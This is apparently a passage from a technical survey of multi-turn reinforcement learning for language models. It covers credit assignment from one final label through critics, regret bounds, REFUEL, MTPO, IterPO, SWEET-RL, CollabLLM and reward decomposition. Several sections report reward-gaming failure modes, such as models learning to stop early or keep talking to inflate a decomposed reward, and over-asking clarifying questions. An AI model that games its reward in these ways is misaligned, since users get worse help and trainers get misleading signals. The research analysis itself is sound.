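Training with one score per dialogue (GRPO) improved all three models, but turn-level credit (MICA) improved them more. MICA also used more information because the judge scored every turn, so the gap can't be attributed only to distributing the same score better. The training environment was also adapted from the benchmark. On EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional intelligence, the largest model improved only from 74.0 to 74.6 with GRPO and to 75.7 with MICA.

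### What a critic adds and risks

To train a critic that estimates V(s), a developer can copy the final label to every state in the conversation and fit the critic to these copies. Some states will get a 1 in one conversation and a 0 in another, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of these labels, which is the value. *AutoPSV* (2024) applies this to step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems. Its model, trained only on whether final answers were correct, learns to score a partial solution by its chance of ending in a correct answer.

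In the laptop example, an accurate critic predicts a 0.4 chance of approval after an immediate answer. With that prediction as the turn 2 baseline, a thorough answer gets 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 if the user approves and −0.4 if not. Its average credit is +0.10, its true advantage. With the fixed baseline of 0.55, the average would be −0.05, because the thorough answer would also be penalized for the poor opening. But even a perfect critic reduces the average squared credit at turn 2 by only 9%, because the user's verdict still depends largely on chance.

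Replacing the label with the critic's next prediction can reduce the noise much further. The immediate answer then gets V(after A) − V(start) = 0.4 − 0.55 = −0.15, which is the correct advantage. Computing it takes only one conversation, and the result doesn't depend on the user's label.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the standard method with a critic, usually combines the two approaches through generalized advantage estimation. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the later changes count. For an approved AT conversation, the credit for the immediate answer is

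−0.15 + λ · (1 − 0.4) = −0.15 + 0.6λ

In this conversation, the immediate answer's credit is +0.45 with λ = 1, the same as from REINFORCE, and −0.15 with λ = 0. It is positive for any λ above 0.25.

A lower λ makes training depend more on the critic. Suppose the critic overrates immediate advice, predicting 0.6 after it instead of 0.4. With λ = 0, the immediate answer gets an advantage of +0.05 every time, and more conversations won't correct the sign unless they also correct the critic. With λ = 1, the same error only changes a baseline, which may add noise but can't change the average direction of the update.

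The critic also needs updating as the model trains, because the values it estimates change with the policy. If the assistant learns to answer thoroughly at turn 2, an outdated critic undervalues the clarifying question. Zhang and colleagues avoid using a critic because errors in its estimates can build up over long conversations.

A critic doesn't necessarily make up for a late reward. Wei and colleagues trained models on search and game tasks with PPO, which uses a critic, and GRPO, which doesn't. With both methods, rewards for each turn worked better than a single reward at the end, even when that single reward combined all the turn rewards.

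### Theorems about one label per episode

The calculations so far compare a few known replies. A more general question is whether any method can learn a good policy from one label per conversation when it must also discover how conversations develop. Chatterji and colleagues prove that this is possible under certain assumptions. They measure progress by regret, the total shortfall against the best policy:

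regret after N episodes = Σ ( V* − V of the policy used in that episode )

In the laptop example, the best policy reaches 0.8 and the starting policy 0.55, so each conversation with the starting policy adds 0.25 to the regret. Sublinear regret means the average shortfall per conversation approaches zero.

Their proof assumes S possible states, A possible actions and exactly H turns per episode. It also assumes that the label follows the logistic model introduced earlier, with d features and feature weights whose overall size is at most a known number B.

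The algorithm estimates the weights from past labels and the transition probabilities from counts. It then picks the policy with the highest predicted approval plus a bonus for whatever it has seen too rarely to judge. This optimism makes it try unfamiliar strategies until it has enough evidence against them. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its regret is with high probability at most

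[ H·√((H + S)·S·A) + H² + √(κd)·(d³ + B^(3/2)) ] · √N + (H + S)·H·S·A

Because of the factor √N, training on a hundred times as many conversations reduces the bound on the average shortfall to about a tenth. κ measures how uninformative the labels can become. It is the largest possible value of 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of approval. This expression is about 4 at 55% approval but 101 at 99%, because nearly all the labels are the same.

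For comparison, Chatterji and colleagues give √(H·S·A·N) as the best achievable rate when the learner sees a reward at every step. Making conversations four times as long doubles that rate but multiplies the H² in their own bound by sixteen. The number of features, d, can also grow with the horizon. With one feature for every combination of turn, state and action, d = S·A·H, and the term with d³ grows as H to the power of 3.5. Their bounds are upper bounds, so a better algorithm or proof might lower them.

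Finding the optimistic policy may also take too much computation. A second algorithm avoids this under stronger assumptions about the features, but its regret grows as N^(2/3). Reducing the bound on its average shortfall to a tenth therefore requires a thousand times as many conversations.

Efroni and colleagues study an easier kind of feedback, in which the learner sees a noisy sum of all the step rewards, so each episode gives one equation for those rewards. If a question followed by a thorough answer scores 8 in total, and immediate advice followed by the same answer scores 5, the question's reward is 3 higher than the advice's. From many such equations, the learner can estimate the step rewards by least squares. Over K episodes, their practical algorithm has regret of about S²·A^(3/2)·H^(3/2)·√K when the transitions are unknown and S·A is at least H. The horizon factors in the two papers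 aren't directly comparable, because a total score can be as high as H, while a label is at most 1.

### Asking more than once

If learning from one label per conversation is too inefficient, a developer might ask for several. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides each episode into m equal segments and gives the learner feedback after each. Whether this helps much depends on the kind of feedback.

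For thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, the regret bound contains the factor exp(H·r / 2m), where H is the number of steps, r is the largest possible reward per step and m is the number of labels. With 20 steps and r = 0.5, the factor is about 148 for one label, 12 for two and 3.5 for four. In the worst case, every algorithm provably incurs almost all of this exponential growth. The growth comes from the flat part of the sigmoid, where one better reply hardly changes the chance of a thumbs-up. More labels help because each covers a shorter segment, whose total reward is less extreme.

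For sums, the number of segments makes little difference because a sum doesn't level off. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, find the same contrast in problems with very many states, where rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. They also considered choosing segments based on what happened in the episode, but their analysis gives the best guarantee for equal segments.

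Both papers aim to maximise total reward and use the labels only as evidence about it, whereas Chatterji and colleagues maximise approval itself. The exponential factor is also a worst case. In the laptop example, approval ranges from 30% to 80%, where the sigmoid is fairly steep, so saturation would have little effect. Extra questions can also cause problems. Efroni and colleagues point out that users who have to give more feedback may lose patience and judge the system more harshly.

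### Is feedback on outcomes harder to learn from?

Many researchers expect feedback on outcomes to be much harder to learn from than feedback on every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, challenge this for learning from a fixed dataset. They fit step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, then pass these estimates to an ordinary algorithm that expects step rewards. The additional error is at most about

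H^(3/2) · √( C · log(number of candidate reward functions) / number of trajectories )

The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio of how often a new policy reaches a state-action pair to how often the dataset contains that pair.

When different trajectories pass through the same states, errors that cancel in one trajectory's total show up in the totals of others. If a model overrates the clarifying question by 1 point and underrates the thorough answer by 1 point, its total for CT is still right, but its total for CB is 1 point too high and its total for AT is 1 point too low. Jia and colleagues use this property to prove that learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from steps, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the horizon.

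In a conversation, however, the state is the full history, so two conversations that diverge never reach the same state again. A thorough answer after a question and a thorough answer after advice belong to different states. With two equally likely options at each of ten turns, a particular complete history has a probability of 1 in 1,024, and C for a policy that always produces it is 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for language models whose states contain all previous tokens. Guarantees for step feedback also depend on C, so they weaken too, and the comparison is then little help in judging which feedback is better in practice.

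*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that collect their own data. To come within ε of the best policy, its algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to H³/ε², multiplied by measures of how varied the reachable states are and how complex the candidate functions are. This is only about H times as many episodes as a comparable method needs with step rewards.

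They also construct two-step problems where about d²/ε² episodes suffice with step rewards, where d is the number of features. With only the total reward, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d, even when given all the transition probabilities. Final feedback may therefore not be enough even for short conversations. The difficulty also depends on how the turn rewards combine and what is already known about them.

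Chen and colleagues show that fitting the reward model before optimising the policy, as developers do in standard RLHF, can fail in their setting however much data the learner collects. The fitted reward model can lead the learner to episodes that never reveal the reward model's mistakes. Their own algorithm chooses the reward and value estimates together.

### From the theorems to language models

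None of these results gives the number of conversations a language model would need. The bound from Chatterji and colleagues depends on the number of states. If users had only 1,000 possible messages and the model 1,000 possible replies, there would be 10¹⁵ different histories by the third turn. A language model might need far fewer conversations than the bound suggests, because it can learn from one conversation about others with different wording, but the theorem doesn't cover this kind of generalisation.

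The algorithms in these proofs also differ from the ones developers use. The guarantees from Chatterji and colleagues require deliberate exploration of uncertain strategies, which RLHF's penalty for drift discourages. A proof that some algorithm can learn from one label therefore doesn't show that GRPO or PPO will.

Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap observed in practice probably comes from the algorithms, not the feedback itself. The search experiment by Wei and colleagues is compatible with this view, since the same total reward worked better when it was given turn by turn than when it was all given at the end. But one experiment with a fixed amount of training can't show whether a better algorithm would have closed the gap.

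All these theorems assume that the learner receives feedback in every episode, according to a fixed rule. With real users, the model may affect who leaves a label, and the population of users may change. The learner also needs the transcript. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Zhuo and colleagues showing that if a learner sees only an episode's total reward, without its states and actions, its regret must grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case. A collection of ratings without the conversations, like the one from Anthropic's session survey, can show whether users are satisfied on average but can't be used to assign credit to any turn.

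## Estimating the value of each turn

When every turn gets equal credit, the advantage of the laptop assistant's question shows up only in the average over many conversations. Several methods estimate Q(s, a), the chance of approval after a particular reply, more directly. They still optimize the reward for the whole conversation, and they differ mainly in how they estimate what would have happened after each reply.

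### Training only the last reply

The common shortcut is to train the model only on the last reply. A developer takes a dataset of finished conversations and treats everything up to the last user message as a fixed prompt. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, note that this is appealing because it works with existing training software.

In the laptop example, training on only the last reply teaches the assistant to answer thoroughly, which raises approval from 0.55 to 0.65. But this training treats the opening as part of the prompt, so the assistant still chooses its opening at random and never reaches the 0.8 it would get by asking a question first and then answering thoroughly.

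The histories in the dataset also come from a different model. Suppose an older assistant wrote them and asked a clarifying question in only 1% of its conversations. If the new assistant asks a clarifying question in half of its conversations, half of its second replies will follow one, but only 1% of its training prompts included one. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch covariate shift. The model also never practises recovering from its own mistakes, because the mistakes in its training histories are another model's.

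Gao and colleagues tested the two problems separately. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B on conversations of up to five turns and had GPT-4 compare its replies with those of the untrained version. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each of the four trained versions, averaged over the five turns. All four used the same kind of update.

| | Trains only the last reply | Trains replies at any turn |
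|---|---|---|
| Histories from the dataset | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Histories from the current model and a simulated user | 54.2% | 56.3% |

Fixing either problem helped, and fixing both helped more. When the last replies also came from the dataset, the trained model won only 46.7% of comparisons, so it was worse than before training. The differences are small, however. Each win rate at a single turn comes from 500 conversations and has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

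In a second experiment, the user's messages came from existing datasets and didn't depend on the model's replies. On UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks, training only the last reply gave a win rate of 70.4% when the conversation histories came from the dataset. Training replies at any turn gave 34.4% with the same histories and 79.6% with histories containing the model's own replies. Training earlier replies can therefore lower the win rate if the histories contain the dataset's replies instead of the model's.

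### Two futures from one history

The version that fixes both problems is REFUEL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose. It works in rounds, and each training example takes five steps:

1. The current model talks to a user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two replies, a and a′, to the same history s.
3. Both versions of the conversation continue to the end.
4. A reward model scores the two complete conversations, τ and τ′.
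5. Training adjusts the probabilities of a and a′ to fit the difference between the scores.

Suppose the chosen turn is the first one in the laptop conversation, and the two replies are the clarifying question and immediate advice. The starting policy then picks a thorough or brief answer at random in each branch, so there are four equally likely pairs. If the reward model knows the true chance of approval, it produces these differences:

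| Branch with the question | Branch with the advice | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough answer (0.8) | Thorough answer (0.5) | 0.3 |
| Thorough answer (0.8) | Brief answer (0.3) | 0.5 |
| Brief answer (0.6) | Thorough answer (0.5) | 0.1 |
| Brief answer (0.6) | Brief answer (0.3) | 0.3 |

The average is 0.3, which equals Q(question) − Q(advice) = 0.7 − 0.4. In the second and third rows, the later answers also differ, but their effects cancel on average. So the difference between two final rewards is an unbiased estimate of how much better one reply is than the other at the point where the conversations split.

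If a developer used raw labels instead of a reward model, the question would win (y − y′ = +1) in 42% of pairs, lose in 12% and tie in 46%. The average difference would still be 0.3, but the variance would be 0.45 instead of 0.02. An accurate reward model therefore reduces the number of pairs needed by a factor of more than 20. But if the reward model is wrong about one kind of conversation, its error biases the estimate.

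The fitting step comes from a standard result. If a developer wants to raise the expected reward while penalizing changes to the policy, the best new policy is

π_new(a | s) = π(a | s) · exp( η · Q(s, a) ) / Z(s)

where η sets how large the change may be, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(s) would require the value of every possible reply. But it is the same for both replies, so it cancels when we compare them:

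(1/η) · [ log( π_new(a | s) / π(a | s) ) − log( π_new(a′ | s) / π(a′ | s) ) ] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

REFUEL replaces the right-hand side with the observed difference in reward, r(τ) − r(τ′), and minimises the squared error between the two sides. Least squares fits the average, so random variation between pairs doesn't bias the result, and the method needs no separate critic. With η = 5, a difference of 0.3 multiplies the odds of asking the question by e^1.5, or about 4.5, raising its probability from 0.50 to 0.82. The model then generates new conversations, because the value of a reply depends on how the model continues the conversation.

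Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can match any policy that its training conversations cover, as long as the squared error stays small on average. After T rounds, the shortfall of the best policy found so far is at most of the order of

H · √(1/T) + H · √( C_s · C_a · ε )

Here ε is the remaining squared error. C_s measures how much more often the comparison policy reaches a history than the training policies do, and C_a measures the same for giving a reply. If the model almost never asks clarifying questions, these ratios are very large for a policy that always asks, so the guarantee for that policy is weak. Gao and colleagues point out that methods of this kind don't explore strategically, so we shouldn't expect them to find the best policy overall.

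In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-70B played the user and a published reward model scored the conversations, so no person took part in training or judging. REFUEL's win rate over the untrained model rose from 54.6% at the first turn to 59.4% at the fifth. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with REFUEL outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama at turns 4 and 5, which Gao and colleagues emphasise as an advantage in long dialogues. Over all five turns, however, the larger model averaged 61.2% and REFUEL at most 56.6%.

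These models are now old, but branching is still used. In the latest version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe most multi-turn training as GRPO or PPO applied to whole conversations, but they also describe one line of work that branches from intermediate states to credit individual turns.

### Preferences between whole conversations

Also in 2024, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues introduced Multi-turn Preference Optimisation (MTPO) in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. MTPO learns from a judge's choice between two complete conversations with the same opening context, so it needs no scores.

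Scores can't represent every set of preferences. For example, a judge might prefer a lively lesson to a thorough one, a thorough one to a short one, and a short one to a lively one. MTPO therefore looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Like RLHF, it also penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model.

To credit individual replies, Shani and colleagues define a new kind of Q-value. Apart from the penalty, it is the probability that a conversation continuing from reply a beats another complete conversation generated by the current policy. That other conversation starts from the opening, whereas REFUEL's second branch starts from the same history as its first.

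Suppose, in the laptop example, that the judge prefers an approved conversation to a disapproved one and picks at random when both have the same label. A conversation with probability q of approval then beats a randomly chosen one with probability ½ + (q − 0.55)/2. Opening with a question wins 57.5% of the time, and immediate advice wins 42.5%. A thorough answer after immediate advice wins only 47.5%, because many of the conversations it is compared with began with a question. Training still favours it over a brief answer at that point, which wins 37.5%.

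The update resembles REFUEL's, with an added pull towards the reference model μ:

π_new(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s)^(αη) · π(a | s)^(1−αη) · exp( η · Q(s, a) )

The constant α sets the strength of that pull. Shani and colleagues prove that, with exact Q-values and a suitable η, the policy's distance from the equilibrium after t updates is at most proportional to 1/t. For language models, they estimate the Q-values with a critic that outputs one number per turn.

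In the main experiment, a teacher model explains a topic to a student model that has its own preferred way of learning. Both were versions of T5, an older Google model, with 770 million or 3 billion parameters. Gemini Ultra supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the experiment measures agreement with Gemini. When trained with a variant of MTPO, the 3-billion-parameter teacher won 95% of comparisons against one trained on judgements of single replies, and 86% against a multi-turn teacher that learned from a reward model fitted to the same kind of preferences.

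Another baseline resembled the shared-history estimate. The developers continued two candidate replies to the end, recorded which conversation was better, and used the results to train a single-turn reward model. In an evaluation with a smaller judge, the teacher trained with this reward model won 48.5% of comparisons against the one trained on direct judgements of replies, and lost to MTPO 60% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that such estimates become biased as the policy changes. REFUEL reduces this problem by generating new pairs in every round.

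MTPO also did well on a task with a true score, a simulated car dealership where the reward was the sale price. With a learned preference model, it scored 58.6, compared with 53.2 for multi-turn RLHF and 58.4 for reinforcement learning on the price itself. Shani and colleagues call the work a proof of concept because the models were small and other models played every human role.

### Learning from conversations that users have already had

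Jiang and colleagues point out that comparing two conversations is often impractical when they are long. REFUEL needs two continuations of each history, while Jiang and colleagues' method, IterPO, needs only one conversation per user and an outcome at the end. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, a version of their paper listed for the ICLR 2026 conference, calls the method Iterative GRPO.

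The developer deploys the current model and records a batch of conversations with their outcomes. Each reply, together with the history before it, becomes a training example whose target is the return from that turn. A reward model fitted to these examples learns Q(s, a). The developer then runs ordinary single-turn GRPO, in which the model writes several replies to a recorded history and the learned Q-function scores them, so nobody has to continue the conversation. The developer deploys the new model, collects another batch and repeats.

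A Q-function fitted to the earlier batch of 1,000 laptop conversations scores the question at about 0.7 and immediate advice at 0.4. The comparison between users is fair because the assistant chose its opening at random and had no information about them except their message.

The method relies on the policy improvement theorem. If the new policy's replies have at least as high an average Q-value as the old policy's in every state, the new policy is at least as good over the whole conversation. This holds because we can switch to the new policy one turn at a time, starting with the first. At each switch, the old policy still handles all the later turns, as in the definition of the Q-values, so the expected reward stays the same or rises.

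But the Q-values are then too low for replies that only the new policy can follow up well, so one round may not be enough. Suppose that after the assistant asks a question, 80% of users approve if it then answers thoroughly and 10% approve if it answers briefly. If the old assistant answers briefly 90% of the time, the value after the question is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17, while the value after immediate advice is 0.32. The first round therefore discourages questions while it teaches the assistant to answer thoroughly. Once the assistant always answers thoroughly, the value is 0.8 after a question and 0.5 after immediate advice. The next round can measure this change only if the assistant still asks questions sometimes.

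Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the Q-function is unreliable for replies that the deployed model rarely gives. They suggest randomly varying the tone, length or emoji use of its replies to collect more diverse data. The conversations would then come from a different policy than the one being evaluated, which requires a statistical correction. The method also needs some successful conversations to start with.

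They tested IterPO on six negotiation tasks, with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B playing both sides. Each of the four rounds used 400 conversations. Rules converted the final deal into a reward, and a discount factor of 0.9 per turn favoured quick agreements. The table shows the average discounted reward in new scenarios.

| Task | Before training | GRPO on each reply separately | Every message labeled by whether the talks ended in agreement | IterPO |
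|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Project negotiation between two parties | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

IterPO had the highest average in five of the six tasks, though its lead in the sales task is negligible. The method in the fourth column is the closest to training on approval labels, because it gives every message in a conversation the same binary label. That label shows only whether the two sides agreed, whereas IterPO also used information about how good the deal was, so the gap between the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of better credit assignment.

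The trained model asked about the other side's priorities and proposed complete agreements sooner. In two of the tasks, it also learned, without being instructed to, to concede less important issues in return for gains on more important ones. Part of the improvement came from shorter conversations, but undiscounted rewards also rose in all six tasks.

IterPO doesn't need a simulated user during training, but a model generated all the recorded conversations in these experiments, so the results don't show how well the method works with the rare and biased labels that real users leave.

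### A critic that knows the answer

A question is hard to evaluate before the user has answered it, but easier if we know what the user needs. For example, if a technician has found that a slow laptop has a failing hard drive, we can tell that asking about strange noises is more useful than asking about browser tabs.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic with this kind of advantage. In its main task, a simulated user wants a Python function of up to 50 lines but gives only a rough description. The assistant has up to ten rounds to ask about the details and write the code. The simulated user, played by Llama-3.1-70B, can see a reference solution. Software runs ten hidden tests on the assistant's code and gives a reward of 1 if it passes all ten and 0 otherwise.

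Training uses 15,000 recorded conversations and has two stages. In the first, the critic compares pairs of conversations about the same task, one with a higher reward than the other. It gives every turn a score A(s, a, c), where c is the reference solution, and its training minimises

−log σ( β · Σ A(turns of the better conversation) − β · Σ A(turns of the worse one) )

The critic is a language model. It scores a reply by how much more probable the reply's tokens have become, on average, since the critic's training began. In the second stage, the assistant writes 16 candidate replies to each recorded history. The critic ranks them, and training makes a reply from the upper half more likely and one from the lower half less likely. The assistant never sees the reference solution, so it has to learn which questions bring out the missing information.

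The table shows how often each version of Llama-3.1-8B wrote code that passed all ten tests.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% |
| Preferring better conversations as a whole (multi-turn DPO) | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2% |

SWEET-RL matched the result of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. But without the reference solution, it did worse than multi-turn DPO, which has no critic and treats all the turns in a conversation alike. Scoring individual turns was therefore not enough by itself, and most of the benefit seems to come from giving the critic the reference solution. When Zhou and colleagues also tried a critic that didn't average over tokens, the assistant's replies became shorter and shorter, and its success rate fell to 3.6%.

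A critic that is given the answer might favour lucky guesses. If the assistant immediately tells the user to replace the hard drive, the critic will score that reply highly whenever the drive is the problem. If the drive is the problem in one laptop in ten, accurate scores will penalise the guess in the other nine cases, and the average score will be right. But SWEET-RL uses the scores only to rank replies, which discards the size of the gains and losses, so the average may not be exactly right.

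For approval labels, the larger difficulty is getting the extra information. Most conversations have no equivalent of code's reference solution to show what would have made the user give a thumbs-up. A developer might use something the user revealed later, such as which fix worked, but only some conversations would include this.

### Simulating what follows

The most direct way to estimate Q(s, a) is to try a reply and see how the conversation ends. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), the source of the books, hats and balls task, used a negotiating program that simulated the rest of the dialogue for several candidate messages and sent the one with the best expected result.

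Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, use simulated continuations during training instead. For each candidate reply, the model and a simulated user continue the conversation several times. The reply's score is the average reward of the resulting conversations:

score(a | s) = E[ R(whole conversation) | s, a ]

This is Q(s, a) with a limit on how far ahead the simulation runs. R is a score for the completed task plus another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and is given the user's goal, such as the article the user wants to write.

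One of the paper's examples closely resembles the laptop conversation. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code immediately but makes choices the user didn't request, such as removing common words. The other asks about the user's requirements. A model that rated the helpfulness of single replies gave the code a higher score. Both replies scored zero on the task itself, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the simulation ran two or three turns ahead, the question scored much higher.

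Longer simulations generally produced better results in document editing, but Wu and colleagues recommend simulating two turns ahead to limit computation. A reply then gets no credit for benefits that appear later.

Their model started from Llama-3.1-8B. In tests with simulated users, the version that kept generating new comparisons during training did better than the original model, even when the original had instructions to ask questions:

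| Task | Original model | Original model told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document editing (similarity to the target text) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming (average pass rate) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics (correct answers) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues then ran a study with 201 paid participants, who each wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. At the end, they rated the document and the whole interaction from 1 to 10. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and participants needed 10.4% less time than with the original model. These ratings were used only to evaluate CollabLLM, which was trained without any human ratings.

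Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. In a separate test on questions about short texts, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also asked for clarification on 28% of unambiguous questions, up from about 10%.

### Why branching needs simulated users

A developer can return a language model to any point in a conversation by giving it the same history again, without any trace of the first attempt. Gao and colleagues therefore call such resets trivial for text generation. These resets work for the model but not for the user, who may have remembered yesterday's update, lost patience or fixed the laptop since answering the clarifying question. Even if the user agrees to start again, their state of mind has changed, so the second label doesn't show what they would have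 said the first time.

A developer can't observe how the same conversation would have gone with a different reply. Researchers who study cause and effect face the same problem with drugs, since a patient can't both take a drug and go without it. They usually compare groups of patients. A developer can compare groups of users at the first turn, because many people begin with similar messages. By the fifth turn, hardly any two users share a history, so the methods differ in how much they can learn from real users.

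| Method | What one training example requires | Can real users provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| REFUEL | Two continuations of the same history | Only at the first turn, with two users |
| CollabLLM | Continuations of every candidate reply | Only at the first turn, with several users |
| MTPO | Two conversations with the same opening, and a judge | Yes, with two users |
| SWEET-RL | Two conversations about the same task, and a reference solution | Yes, if two users have the same task |
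| IterPO | One conversation and its outcome | Yes |

Simulated users remove this limit but introduce their own errors. In the programming task, the simulated user can look up every detail in the reference code. Zhou and colleagues concede that a real person may have only a general idea of what they want. Such a person might not be able to answer the questions the assistant has learned to ask.

In the earlier case, half of the laptop users close the window when they see the clarifying question, so its true approval rate is 0.35, compared with 0.40 for immediate advice. If the simulated user always answers the question, the estimate from the simulated branches is that asking it raises the chance of approval by 0.30, even with an accurate reward model. In fact, asking it lowers the chance by 0.05. Simulating more conversations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error, so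 training teaches the assistant to ask a question that drives users away.

Jiang and colleagues cite the difficulty of building faithful simulators as a reason to learn from recorded conversations, though they don't measure how large simulator errors are. CollabLLM's results with real participants suggest that a simulator can be good enough for some tasks. But the participants were paid to stay for at least eight turns, so the study couldn't show whether the assistant's questions would make ordinary users leave.

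A developer can check for this kind of error by giving each opening to a random group of real users and treating any who leave as dissatisfied. With about 16 conversations per opening, the gap between the simulated +0.30 and the true −0.05 is two standard errors. Finding out which opening is better takes longer, because a true difference of 0.05 reaches two standard errors only after about 750 conversations per opening.

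## Splitting the final label into turn rewards

Branching and critics estimate how a conversation will go after a particular reply. Reward decomposition instead works backwards from finished conversations. It replaces the single reward for a conversation with one reward per turn, chosen so that the turn rewards add up to the original. If conversations that contain a clarifying question tend to end with higher scores, the question gets a higher reward. The developer can then train each reply on its own reward, as in standard RLHF, without generating any further turns.

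### Fitting the sum

The usual method is least squares. If R is the final score and r(s, a) is the reward for reply a after history s, training minimises the following quantity, averaged over conversations:

( R − [ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ] )²

R can be a graded score or an approval label. With approval labels, the sum moves towards the chance of approval.

This works in the original laptop example, where the four paths CT, CB, AT and AB have approval rates of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Rewards of 0.5 for the question, 0.2 for immediate advice, 0.3 for a thorough answer and 0.1 for a brief one add up to the approval rate on each path. The question earns 0.3 more than the advice, which is the true difference in value, even though the question's benefit appears only at the end.

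### What the total leaves open

These are not the only turn rewards that fit. The developer can add any constant to both turn-1 rewards and subtract it from both turn-2 rewards:

| Constant added at turn 1 | Question | Advice | Thorough | Brief | Total for CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| +0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

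When every conversation has two turns, the choice of rewards makes no difference, because all four totals stay the same. But if the assistant can end the conversation after its first reply, the rewards in the second row give it 0.9 for asking the question and stopping, and only 0.8 for going on to answer it. If the assistant can add a third turn that scores like another thorough answer, the rewards in the third row raise its total from 0.8 to 1.5, so it learns to keep talking. Two-turn conversations provide no evidence against either behaviour.

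Labels from conversations of different lengths can determine the constant. If 20% of users approve when the conversation stops after the question, the question's reward must be 0.2. But users who leave that early often give no label.

The split is even less certain when the turn reward takes the history as input, because the reward for the second reply can then depend on the first reply. The fit could give both openings 0 and assign the whole 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 or 0.3 to the second reply. A policy trained on the sum would still learn to ask the question, for the same reason that telescoping rewards preserve the objective. But if the developer trains each reply only on its own reward, the question has no advantage over immediate advice. Another split with the same totals could give the advice the higher reward at turn 1 and make up the difference at turn 2.

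### When one turn depends on another

Hiding the history from the turn reward removes this second ambiguity, but then the rewards miss interactions between turns, as in the logistic model. Suppose CT earns 0.8 and the other three paths earn 0.4. If all four paths are equally common, the best additive fit is:

| Path | True approval | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Question, thorough answer (CT) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
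| Question, brief answer (CB) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Advice, thorough answer (AT) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Advice, brief answer (AB) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The fit gives a thorough answer 0.2 more than a brief one after either opening, but a thorough answer actually adds 0.4 after a question and nothing after immediate advice. The error also depends on the policy that produced the data. If the assistant asks the question in 90% of conversations, a new fit gives a thorough answer 0.36 more than a brief one, even after immediate advice.

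CT still has the highest total here, so a policy that maximises the sum makes the right choices, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose users are annoyed when they answer a question and get a brief reply, so that CT earns 0.8, CB 0.1, AT 0.5 and AB 0.6. The additive fit then predicts 0.6, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4. CB's low approval lowers the reward for every question, so the fit favours AT, which only 50% of users approve of.

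A developer therefore has to choose between rewards that may miss how turns work together and rewards that can fit the final scores in many different ways. Evidence about individual turns can help reduce that ambiguity.

### Final scores and listeners' faces

*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes GELI, a method that combines final scores with facial expressions. The data came from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations between people, which lasted 31 minutes on average. After each conversation, the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt overall.

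For each turn, a classifier labeled the listener's expression 1 if it was positive and 0 otherwise. The reward model then had to satisfy two demands at once:

λ · (squared error of the sum) + (1 − λ) · (squared error against the expression labels)

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The model reads only text, including the conversation history, so it needs no camera after training. To save computation, training estimated the sum by random sampling instead of scoring every turn.

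The turn rewards predicted the final scores with a root-mean-square error of 13.1 points when fitted to those scores alone, and 13.3 with the facial labels added. Always guessing the average gave an error of 15.7, so the decomposition accounted for only about 30% of the variation. Two other decompositions, RUDDER and IRCR, did worse than guessing the average. RUDDER credits each turn with the change in a predicted final score, and IRCR spreads the score uniformly across the turns.

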